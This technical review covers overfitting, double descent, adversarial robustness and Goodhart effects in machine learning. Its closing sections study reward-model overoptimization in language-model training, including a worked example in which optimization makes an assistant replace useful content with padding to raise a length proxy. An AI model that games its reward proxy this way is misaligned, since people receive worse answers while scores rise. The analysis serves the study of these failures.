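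The equation also implies that grokking will not occur if nuisance features outnumber examples. The nuisance features can then fit every label exactly, so q is zero, no error is left to strengthen the core feature, and test accuracy ends at chance. θ can grow without weight decay. With weight decay λ, it settles at a lower value, 1 − λ/(εq). In this experiment εq is 0.001, so the core feature vanishes when λ is 0.001. Gning and Dohmatob calculate that test accuracy cannot reach 95% once λ exceeds about a sixth of εq.

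The late improvement in this model therefore comes from further optimizing the proxy, which is the squared error. The fit is already perfect by then only if it is measured by accuracy. In Nanda and colleagues' network, by contrast, the loss was already near zero, and the added penalty produced most of the late improvement. Neither improvement came from optimizing training accuracy further, so neither case shows that a proxy becomes safe if it is optimized hard enough.

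### Features learned at different speeds

Grokking tasks have clean labels. With noisy labels, test error can fall, rise and fall again over training time for a simpler reason, which Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, worked out for linear regression. They assume many more examples than features. Gradient descent learns the weight on a high-variance feature quickly and the weight on a low-variance feature slowly, and each feature makes its own contribution to the test error:

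$$U_i(t) = S_i\,a_i^{2t} + v\,(1-a_i^{t})^2, \qquad a_i = 1 - \eta\sigma_i^2$$

Here Sᵢ is the strength of the signal in feature i, σᵢ² is the feature's variance, η is the step size, t is the number of steps, and v is the noise variance divided by the number of examples. The first term is signal that training has not yet learned, and the second is noise that it has learned. Each Uᵢ falls and then rises, as classical theory predicts, but Uᵢ reaches its minimum much later for the slow feature than for the fast one.

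One of their examples has two features with equal signal strength, 2.25, and variances of 1 and 0.0225. The step size is 0.05. If we set v at 2, the formula gives these excess errors:

| Steps | Fast feature | Slow feature | Total | Total if only the fast feature picks up noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 2.17 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| 80 | 1.94 | 1.89 | 3.83 | 3.81 |
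| 700 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 3.06 | 2.47 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The total error falls, rises and falls again, although the model's capacity doesn't change at step 80. There is no interpolation threshold either, because two features cannot fit many noisy examples exactly. By step 10,000, training has fitted the noise through both features, and the error has risen back to 4.00.

This answers Rohin Shah's doubt that gradient descent would rearrange a network to make memorized noise harmless. In the table, the harm done through the fast feature is permanent, and the total improves only because the model is learning something else at the same time, not because gradient descent has rearranged the network. A rearrangement does occur in the cleanup phase of grokking, but weight decay drives it.

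Increasing the step size for the slow feature about 44-fold makes both features reach their minimum together. The total then falls to 2.12 before it rises, which is lower than at either dip. Heckel and Yilmaz similarly adjusted the step sizes of different layers in two image networks. This removed the second rise and fall and improved the results of early stopping.

The second fall lasts only if the slow features are cleaner than the fast ones, as in the last column. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* assumes this in its model. Like that paper and Heckel and Yilmaz, *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) attributes double descent over training time to differences in how fast a model learns its features or layers. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) adds that in a two-layer model the speeds can differ even when the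 features have equal variances, because some features are more strongly related to the output.

Tests on ResNet18 give the explanation some support. On CIFAR-10, *When and how epochwise double descent happens* reports no second fall in error when fewer than about 2.5% of the labels are wrong. At the standard width and with 2.5–5% wrong labels, the error was lowest at the end of training, so early stopping gave a worse network. With 10% wrong, the first dip was lower than the second, so early stopping gave a better one. Removing fine detail from the training images, by keeping only the 100 directions with the most variance, eliminated the second fall and reduced accuracy. Both effects would be expected if the fine detail was informative but slow to learn.

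Another experiment counts against the hypothesis in *Deep Double Descent* that the peak in test error appears as the training procedure becomes able to fit the whole dataset. At each stage of training, the researchers replaced the final layer's weights with an estimate of the values they would eventually reach. The procedure still went from fitting part of the training set to fitting all of it, but the peak disappeared, and test error was no higher than with ordinary training.

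### Fine-tuning past the minimum of validation loss

For language models, validation loss rarely measures what developers want. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 models on roughly 13,000 prompts with answers, most of them written by people it had hired. Validation loss was lowest after one pass through this data and then rose, so by the usual definition the models overfitted. OpenAI trained for 16 passes anyway, because further passes improved both human preference ratings and the scores from a reward model.

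Validation loss on such data depends on the probability the model gives to one person's exact wording. Suppose a question has two equally good answers and the held-out example contains the first. A model that gives each answer a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. If further training raises the second answer's probability to 90% and lowers the first's to 10%, the loss rises to 2.30, though every answer the model produces is still good. Overconfidence also raises the loss, but someone reading one answer cannot see how confident the model was.

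This is better described as a disagreement between two proxies than as an exception to Goodhart's law. Held-out data removes the luck of the training sample from the estimate, but the probability of a reference answer still doesn't measure helpfulness. Human ratings are closer to the true objective, though raters make mistakes too. The InstructGPT paper selected its final supervised models by reward-model score, another proxy that developers can overoptimize. Its brief remark about overfitting doesn't establish how many passes through the data would have been too many.

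### Reinforcement learning on one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model already trained on a great deal of mathematics, on a single problem. At each step the model produced many answers, a program checked whether each was correct, and training made the correct ones more likely.

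Training a language model on a single problem raised its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Its average accuracy on six mathematical benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, about the same as after training on 1,200 problems. The model had nearly mastered the training problem within about 100 steps, but its test accuracy kept improving long afterwards. After well over a thousand steps, its answers to the training problem became a mixture of correct calculation and unreadable text in several languages, but its answers to test problems were still readable.

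Some of the later progress can come from the reward. The method compares the answers within a group, so a group of entirely correct answers provides no training signal from the reward. But with eight answers to a group and 99% accuracy, about one group in thirteen still contains a mistake. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to this part of the objective rather than to weight decay, which distinguishes the later progress from grokking as Nanda and colleagues use the term. Wang and colleagues also used a bonus for varied answers, which helped test accuracy keep improving.

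Their own controls suggest caution about the reward, however. Training with the bonus for variety alone, and no reward for correctness, raised MATH500 accuracy by 27.4 percentage points. That is nearly three quarters of the full gain. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) pursued the point in *Spurious Rewards*, using the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These were its gains on the same test:

| What training rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
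|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Correct answers to a single problem | 26.0 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Answers in the required format | 13.8 |

A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability it showed on the test. Shao and colleagues found that this model often reasons by writing code, that it is more accurate when it does, and that training with spurious rewards made it do so more often. The same rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo.

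The one-example result therefore shows that test accuracy can keep rising long after training accuracy has stopped improving, but it is weak evidence that optimizing a correct reward harder caused the rise. The random-reward result is more instructive for Goodhart arguments, because performance improved even though the proxy had no relation to the true objective. Improvement on the true objective does not by itself show that the proxy is a good one.

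### Repeated passes and longer pretraining

Pretraining, the initial training of a language model on a large body of text, normally uses most of the text only once or a few times. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked what a developer should do with unlimited computing power but limited text. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens (words or parts of words), a tiny amount by current standards.

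With the usual settings, validation loss eventually rose as the researchers added passes through the data or parameters to the model, consistent with the classical warning about overfitting. The best weight decay was about 30 times the customary value. With that weight decay and the other training settings tuned, larger models always did better, and the loss fell along a smooth curve towards a limit. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the limit further. The researchers estimated that the baseline would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination.

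Kim and colleagues' result resembles the effect of the tuned ridge penalty in linear regression, which removed the peak near the interpolation threshold. More optimization hurt under one objective but helped under another that penalized large weights more heavily. The researchers chose the penalty by validation loss, and the gains on that proxy carried over to standard benchmarks.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that longer pretraining can make a language model perform worse after fine-tuning. The researchers compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. The model kept improving between 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. But after they fine-tuned both versions to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version scored over 2% worse than the earlier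 one on several standard benchmarks.

They attribute the harm to the model's growing sensitivity to changes in its weights. As pretraining continues, a change of a given size does more damage to what the model has learned, whether the change comes from fine-tuning or random noise. Past some point, this extra damage outweighs the gains from additional pretraining.

Ordinary overfitting can't explain why OLMo-1B did worse after fine-tuning when it was pretrained for longer, because the longer run added text instead of repeating a fixed set until the model had memorized it. Testing on more held-out text would not have revealed the problem either, since the model was still getting better at predicting new text. For a developer who intends to fine-tune, pretraining loss is a proxy for performance after fine-tuning. Here the proxy kept improving while that performance declined, which is a strong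 Goodhart effect, though the decline was modest. In InstructGPT, validation loss got worse while the models improved for their users. A developer who watched only validation loss would therefore have stopped training too early with InstructGPT and too late with OLMo-1B.

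## Models that improve on average and get worse for some inputs

Test error averages over inputs in the proportions in which they normally occur. If a rare type of input makes up 1% of cases, a model can get 60% of them wrong and add only 0.6 percentage points to its test error. Inputs constructed to fool the model barely affect the average, because they almost never turn up by chance. For a developer who cares about rare cases or deliberate attacks, average test error is therefore itself a proxy, and it can improve while performance on those inputs gets worse. Researchers found most of the known examples between 2020 and 2024, in theory and in models small by current standards.

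### Longer training and attacked images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In photographs the change can be too small to see. The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on such inputs. If f is the network, xᵢ a training image, yᵢ its label and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel value, the aim is to find parameters that minimize

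$$\sum_i \max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon} \text{loss}\big(f(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

At each step, an attack algorithm looks for the change δ that raises the loss most, and the network then learns from the altered image.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that networks trained this way overfit badly. They measured robust error, which is the error on test images after an attack, as well as ordinary test error. The table compares each network at the point where its robust error was lowest with the same network at the end of training:

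| Dataset | Robust error, lowest | Robust error, end | Ordinary error, same point | Ordinary error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

In the first three rows, the extra training made the networks slightly better on ordinary images and seven or eight points worse on attacked ones. A developer who watched only ordinary test error would have let training run to the end. On ImageNet both errors rose, though they fluctuated widely between passes.

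The proxy here is the loss on attacked training images, which kept falling, and the goal is low error on attacked test images. This is a strong Goodhart effect, yet ordinary training to a perfect fit does little harm on the same datasets. Whether overfitting is benign therefore depends on the training objective as well as on the network and the images.

Early stopping worked better than any other single remedy that Rice and colleagues tried, including weight decay and several ways of altering the training images. With early stopping, plain adversarial training also matched TRADES, a newer method whose reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 had been regarded as a substantial advance. When TRADES ran to the end of training, its robust error rose to 50.6%. These stopping points were chosen using the test images, but a check with 1,000 held-out training images gave almost the same result.

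Rice and colleagues found, however, that their widest networks were the most robust. Robust error followed a double descent curve as width increased. Longer training hurt at every width, but greater width reduced both the lowest robust error during training and the error at the end. *Deep Double Descent* treats size and training time as two ways to raise the same quantity, effective model complexity, but for attacked images their effects have to be considered separately.

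### Why fitted noise makes a model easier to attack

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, identified wrong labels as one cause of vulnerability to attack. They proved a theorem about every classifier that fits noisy data exactly, whatever its form. In a simple case, the inputs fall into K equally common clusters of radius ρ, all inputs in a cluster share the same correct label, and each training label is wrong with probability η. Then, with 95% probability, every cluster contains at least one mislabelled training example if the number of examples n satisfies

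$$n \ge \frac{K}{\eta}\,\ln(20K)$$

The classifier reproduces each of those wrong labels, and every other input in the cluster lies within 2ρ of a mislabeled point. Anyone who can move inputs that far can therefore make the classifier fail on every input in the cluster.

With 100 clusters and 1% wrong labels, about 76,000 examples are enough to make it likely that every cluster contains a wrong label. With 1,000 examples, only about a tenth of the clusters would contain one, so more data makes a classifier that fits every label exactly easier to attack. Ordinary test error can stay at zero as the data grows, because the classifier may be wrong only at the mislabelled points.

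This last possibility also limits what the theorem proves. It shows that a misclassified input exists nearby, but an attacker who doesn't know the training data might never find a single isolated point. For images, making 2ρ too small to notice would require a huge number of clusters. Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorized noise alone can explain, and that removing the wrong labels would not make them robust.

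Their experiments show the effect in trained networks. In one, every example was a copy of one of two handwritten digits with random noise added to the pixels. As the proportion of wrong labels increased over a range, networks that fitted every label still had almost no ordinary test error, but their error under attack rose sharply. The attacked images that fooled a network tended to lie close to mislabelled training examples in its internal representation.

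Adversarial training made networks fit less of the noise. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the 60,000 training images in a set of handwritten digits, or about 9,000 images. An ordinary network fitted all of these labels. An adversarially trained network got 997 training images wrong, 994 of which had random labels, so it still fitted most of the random labels.

Leaving unusual training examples unfitted can also lower accuracy. A photograph of an odd-looking cat is like a mislabelled one in that the other training examples give no reason to call it a cat. Adversarial training tended to leave both kinds unfitted, and the networks then failed on similar odd-looking cats in the test set. On CIFAR-10, ordinary test accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.8% with training against weak attacks and to 81.6% with training against stronger ones.

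Random label noise may exaggerate the problem. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthens the theorem but reports that mistakes by human labellers harm robustness less than uniformly random errors at the same rate. Human mistakes probably concentrate on ambiguous images, which would leave many clusters without a wrong label.

### The same directions under attack

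The linear example of benign overfitting shows why stored noise can be harmless on average and harmful under attack. It had 1,000 data points, ten large directions that determined y, and a million small directions in which the minimum-norm fit stored the noise. Let w be the true weights and ŵ the fitted ones. If an attacker can add any vector of length up to α to the input x, the largest squared error is

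$$\big(\,|x\cdot(\hat w-w)| + \alpha\,\lVert\hat w\rVert\,\big)^2$$

The first term inside the brackets is the ordinary prediction error, which depends on how the stored noise combines with a typical input. The second term depends only on the length of the fitted weight vector, even if typical inputs never point in its direction.

Each stored error e adds e²/10 to the sum of squared weights, so a thousand errors with variance s² add 100s² and give the weights a length of at least 10s. A typical input has a length of about 4.5. A change a tenth as long, 0.45, moves the prediction by roughly 0.0045s if its direction is random. The same change moves the prediction by 4.5s if it is in the direction of the weights, which is a thousand times as far and over forty times the typical error due to noise.

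The attacker builds this change by adding a small amount of each training input's component along the small directions, multiplied by the sign of the error stored there. The stored errors' effects on the prediction nearly cancel for a typical input, but this change makes them add up.

An accidental shift does less damage. The small directions add to the test error in proportion to their variance, so if a new measuring device raised each variance a hundredfold, their contribution would grow from 0.001s² to 0.1s². That increase can still matter, and the original test data would not reveal it.

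Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that this is a general feature of benign overfitting in linear regression. Under conditions that make the ordinary excess error shrink to zero as data accumulates, the error under attack grows without limit unless the noise is very small. In the worked example, with 10,000 data points instead of 1,000, the ordinary excess error from noise is still 0.011s², but the same attack moves the prediction farther, by about 14s. They obtained a similar result for very wide two-layer networks whose weights change little during training.

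Fitting the data exactly adds vulnerability only when the data contain noise. Without noise, the minimum-norm fit is the part of the true weights that lies in the directions of the training inputs, so it can't be longer than the true weights.

A ridge penalty would solve the problem in the worked example, though the model would no longer fit the data exactly. A penalty of 90 reduces the squared length of the weights in the small directions from 100s² to about 1s². It also shrinks the large weights further, but this removes less than 1% of the signal's strength. The penalty works here because the whole signal lies in ten directions. Hao and Zhang prove that when the signal is spread over many directions of slowly declining variance, no ridge penalty can both make the model robust and let its ordinary error shrink as fast as the minimum-norm fit's.

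*Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) proves that, for moderate attacks, adversarial training of a linear classifier can bring both ordinary error and error under attack close to their lowest possible values, even though the classifier fits noisy data. Hao and Zhang consider this consistent with their own theorem because the result assumes a low level of noise.

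### Shortcuts and memorized exceptions

A model can also fail on a group of ordinary, unaltered inputs. A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds for most of the training data but isn't part of what the label means. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied two datasets with such correlations in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. Waterbirds is an artificial set of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits. The task was to recognize blond hair, which is much rarer among men in these portraits than among women.

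Sagawa and colleagues divided each dataset into four groups, such as waterbirds on land, and recorded the error on the worst one. The smallest group made up about 1% of the training data in each case. Networks trained in the ordinary way did badly on it at every size. The researchers therefore reweighted the examples so that each group counted equally in the training loss, and then varied the size of the model. Average test error improved with size, but worst-group error did not:

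| Dataset | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, models that fit every example |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Simulated data | 28.5% | About 55% |

On CelebA, the best small model was the narrowest network tested, and it misclassified 12.4% of the training group on which it did worst. The large networks classified every blond man in the training set correctly but misclassified most of those in the test set.

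The simulation has 3,000 examples with a strong but spurious signal and a weak but genuine one. The spurious signal agrees with the label in 90% of cases, so a model that relies on it gets 2,700 examples right and has to memorize the other 300. The best rule that uses only the genuine signal is wrong about 16% of the time, so a model that relies on that signal has to memorize about 480. Memorizing more examples takes larger weights, and training is biased toward small ones, so the trained model relies on the spurious signal and memorizes the 300 exceptions.

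A small model can't memorize the exceptions, so when the training loss gives more weight to mistakes on the rare groups, the model has to use the genuine signal to avoid them.

Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear classifier with one genuine feature, one spurious feature and many noise features useful only for memorization. If exceptions to the spurious correlation are rare enough and the spurious feature is clean enough, the large model is wrong on at least two thirds of the worst group, which is worse than guessing. In a similar setting without noise features, the model is wrong on less than a quarter of that group.

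The same count suggests that size should help when the spurious signal agrees with the label only half the time. Relying on that signal would then mean memorizing 1,500 examples, while relying on the genuine signal requires less memorization. In the simulations with balanced groups, large models had a lower worst-group error than any small model.

Reweighting fails in large models because it doesn't change where training ends. Once a linear classifier can fit every example, gradient descent approaches the perfect fit with the largest margin, whatever weight each example has in the loss. Removing examples does change where training ends. Sagawa and colleagues discarded examples from the larger groups until all four were the same size, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training data. A large network trained on the remaining examples had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%,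 compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the small reweighted network trained on all the data. With balanced data, larger models improved on both measures.

Sagawa and colleagues also cite several experiments in which larger models performed better on some kinds of changed input. They conclude that the effect of size depends on the dataset, the type of change and the training procedure.

### When every learnable perfect fit relies on the shortcut

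These results don't show whether a better training method could find a perfect fit that ignores the shortcut. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved in *Malign Overfitting* that in some cases no method can.

They consider two training environments, such as two hospitals that supply X-rays. The label y is +1 or −1, and an input from either hospital has the form

$$x = y\,(c + \theta u) + \text{noise}$$

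The vector c is the genuine signal, and u is a spurious one at right angles to it, such as a mark left by the scanner. The number θ, between −1 and 1, differs between hospitals. A linear classifier with weights w is right more than half the time only if w·c + θ(w·u) is positive. If w·u is at least as large as w·c, the classifier does no better than guessing in a new hospital where θ is −1. A classifier is invariant if it ignores u, so its accuracy is the same in every hospital.

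By the theorem, for any two samples of more than 65 examples each, there are signal strengths and a number of dimensions for which three things hold with high probability. Some classifier fits the training data exactly, with a margin. A particular training method that doesn't require an exact fit finds an accurate and almost invariant classifier. But any method that produces an exact fit with a margin yields a classifier that is wrong at least half the time in the worst environment. One condition is that the spurious signal in the second hospital doesn't point too strongly the opposite way, unless that hospital's sample is small enough.

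An exact fit that uses only c exists, but the data don't contain enough information to find it. When inputs have many dimensions, each input is mostly noise, and its noise is nearly at right angles to the noise in every other input. To fit an example with some margin, the classifier has to add some of that example's input to its weights. For examples from the first hospital, this also adds some of u. If θ is 0 in the second hospital, its examples contain no u to cancel it.

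Wald and colleagues' alternative method first trains a separate classifier for each hospital on half the data. It then uses the other half to choose how to combine the two classifiers, requiring that positive cases receive the same average score in both hospitals. The second step sets only two numbers, so it can't meet this requirement just by memorizing the data.

They also simulated five published methods for learning invariant classifiers, with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other. The methods clearly helped in low dimensions, but as the dimension rose and they began to fit every example, their worst-case accuracy fell to that of ordinary training. On Waterbirds, a penalty on unequal error rates worked only until the model could fit all its training data. In the two-step method, the penalty reduced the gap by about 20% on average at every model size.

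The theorem covers only linear classifiers, and it shows that bad cases exist but not that they are common. It doesn't apply to subsampling, because the model doesn't have to fit the discarded examples. But it does show that a training method's preference among perfect fits, however well chosen, is not always enough.

### Image generators that copy their training data

Diffusion models, which generate images, are a newer case. The network learns to predict random noise that has been added to training images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Predicting the noise is a regression problem, so one might expect overfitting to be benign here too.

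Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, show why it is not. They trained networks with between 29,000 and 240 million parameters on small greyscale versions of the CelebA portraits, and gave each image a fixed number m of noisy copies. They compared three errors as the networks grew:

| Images | Added noise | Error as the network grows |
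|---|---|---|
| Training images | Seen in training | Falls to almost zero |
| Training images | New | Falls to a very low level |
| New images | New | Falls, rises to a peak, then settles above its earlier minimum |

The second row shows benign overfitting. The network fits the noise it was trained on and also predicts new noise added to the same images. But a model scored only on its training images scores best by turning a slightly noisy version of one back into that exact image. A generator that does this well reproduces its training data instead of making new pictures.

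This resembles the labelers' consistent mistake in linear regression. The added noise differs from copy to copy, so its effect averages out, but all m copies contain the same image. More copies therefore give the network more information about the images in the sample but none about other images. The variance falls after the peak, as in linear regression, but the bias keeps rising because training moves every sufficiently large network towards the same wrong answer.

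Urfin and colleagues also solved a simpler random-features model. With one noisy copy per image, the second fall in error went below the first minimum, as in ordinary regression. With two copies, the harm was already visible. With m copies per image, the error on new images started to rise when the number of features reached the number of images, n, but peaked only at nm features. Standard diffusion models are trained on about 2,000 noisy copies of each image, so the peak comes at enormous model sizes and practitioners normally see only the rise.

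Unlike the failures on rare groups, this one shows up in the average test loss. It is also uneven, and large models' error is worst on images with very little added noise. The experiments used one dataset and networks far smaller than current generators, but Urfin and colleagues cite earlier work in which leading image models reproduced a non-negligible share of their training images.

Large networks still did best when training stopped early. When the stopping point was chosen by test loss, that loss fell steadily as networks grew, and the large networks stopped this way beat every fully trained network. Two studies from 2025 that Urfin and colleagues cite help explain this. The time a diffusion model needs to produce good images doesn't depend on the size of the training set, but the time before it starts copying training images grows in proportion to that size. A larger dataset therefore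 leaves a longer period in which to stop.

Even then, a standard measure of how closely generated images match real ones got worse over a range of network sizes before improving again. Urfin and colleagues suspect that test loss is an imperfect proxy for image quality, and that using the image measure to decide when to stop training would prevent the worsening.

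## Language models optimized against a learned reward

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. Developers of assistants such as ChatGPT therefore train one model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the first model scores highly. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. Double descent and benign overfitting concern the first stage, while Goodhart arguments mostly concern the second.

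### A reward model, then a policy

In the first stage, people read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model gives each answer a single number r, and training adjusts the model until these numbers predict the choices. The usual formula for the probability that people choose answer y over answer y′ is

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

A response with a 2-point lead therefore has an 88% probability of being preferred. Training the reward model is ordinary supervised learning, with comparisons as the training examples and accuracy on new comparisons as the goal. A large reward model that fits every comparison exactly may still predict new ones well, as image classifiers do.

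In the second stage, the developer keeps the reward model fixed and optimizes the language model (the "policy" in this literature) to get a higher score from it. Predicted approval is the proxy, and people's real approval is the true objective.

An accurate reward model can still give bad results when a policy is optimized against it. Suppose that a reward model misjudges only 1% of a policy's answers, but scores those bad answers higher than any good one. The simplest way to optimize against it is best-of-n selection, which draws n answers and keeps the highest scorer. With one answer, the user gets a misjudged one 1% of the time. With 100, this rises to 63%, because a misjudged answer is selected whenever there is at least one among them. With 1,000, it happens almost every time, even though the reward model still judges 99% of the policy's ordinary answers correctly.

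In the linear example, a deliberate change to the input did a thousand times as much damage as a random change of the same size. Selecting for a high score likewise favors outputs that exploit errors in the learned reward, even though nobody intends any harm.

### The measured curves

To see where optimization starts to hurt, researchers must measure the true objective throughout, and human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled the higher-scoring answer as better in each of 100,000 pairs. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked its gold score.

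They used both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. To measure how far each method had moved the policy π from its starting point π₀, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

For each answer, the ratio is how many times more likely the new policy makes it. Suppose the new policy gives only answers that used to make up a twentieth of the total, in the same proportions as before. Each is now 20 times as likely, so the divergence is ln 20, or about 3.0. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. KL behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues used its square root, d. The average gain in gold score closely followed these curves:

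$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

Here a reflects the early gains and b how quickly further optimization erodes them. Both values depend on the method and the reward model. The formulas were chosen to fit the data rather than derived from a theory, and the second can't hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. The first, however, correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 after the researchers had chosen it using data only up to n = 1,000.

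The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, this is at d = a/2b, where the gain is a²/4b. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, values chosen only to give round numbers, the curve looks like this:

| Answers drawn, n | KL | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |
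| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

The decline past the peak is a strong Goodhart effect. In this example, though, best-of-n does worse than the original policy only with more than 24 million samples per question. Sohl-Dickstein's warning about doing worse than nothing would therefore matter little in practice for best-of-n with these values.

Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further. Its curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain is b times d. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.24, the gain peaks at 1.08, at a distance of about 4.5, or a KL of 20, and falls back to zero at a KL of about 148. In the experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach a similar proxy score, so a given KL doesn't mean the same amount of optimization for both methods.

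### What moved the peak

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores, mainly because b fell smoothly as they grew. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could keep a the same for every size. A small change in b then has a large effect on the peak, because b is in the exponent. In the example above, lowering b from 0.24 to 0.20 moves the peak from a KL of 20 to 55 and raises the gain at the peak from 1.08 to 1.48.

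More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons didn't improve the gold score, while one pass through 8,000 different ones improved it substantially.

Overoptimization differed little between the only two policy sizes tested. The larger policy, with six billion parameters, started from a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

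Gao and colleagues also tried the common safeguard of subtracting a multiple of the KL from the reward, which discourages the policy from moving far. The penalty made the policy settle earlier, much as early stopping would, but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. They suspected this result depended on their training settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in the gold score mainly to the extremal mechanism, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If the proxy's errors were just independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score.

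The gold model is an imperfect substitute for people, as one of the paper's examples shows. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of ten answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a remark about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. The gold score fell and then recovered, but the highest of the three scores went to a wrong answer. The curves are smooth because they average over many questions.

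### A turning point without any noise

Overoptimization can occur even when the reward model has no random errors. In *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) studied problems small enough to solve exactly, such as finding a path across a grid. They optimized many policies for proxies that mixed the true reward with an unrelated one. The true reward dropped before the end of optimization in 19.3% of their experiments.

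Their explanation is geometric. We can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the possible combinations of frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Optimization starts inside the solid and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90° from the one that raises the true reward fastest, both rewards rise at first. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

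A two-dimensional case shows how this works. An assistant writes reports with x units of useful content and y units of padding. The true objective is x, but the proxy is length, x + y. A unit of content takes two units of effort, a unit of padding takes one, and only three units of effort are available:

| Stage | Content x | Padding y | Proxy | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
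| Effort runs out | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| End of optimization | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

At first, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to add content and padding in equal amounts. Once all the available effort is in use, the only way to lengthen the report is to replace each unit of content with two of padding. Nothing here is random or uncertain, so a larger sample of reports would not remove the problem.

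Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to derive an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the drop. A step always raises the true reward if its angle with the proxy, plus the angle between the proxy and the true reward, is less than 90°. In the example, the proxy and the true objective are 45° apart. The first part of the path points directly along the proxy, so it passes this test. The second part is at about 72° to the proxy, which brings the total to about 117°, so the policy should stop when the effort runs out, which is where the true objective peaks. The angle between the path and the proxy never shrinks, so once one step fails the test, all later steps fail it too.

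To use such a rule, a developer needs to know a limit on how far the proxy's direction could be from the true one. Researchers can calculate this limit for a small grid, but nobody knows it for human approval of a language model's answers.

### Whether the true objective recovers

Gao and colleagues did not report a second rise in the average gold score, but this is evidence only about the range they tested, which for best-of-n ended at a KL of about 10. Their formulas can't show whether a second rise occurs at larger distances, because each allows only one peak.

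In double descent, test error starts its second fall at the point where the model can first fit every training example. Policy optimization has no obvious equivalent of this threshold, so it is unclear how far an experiment would have to go to rule out a recovery.

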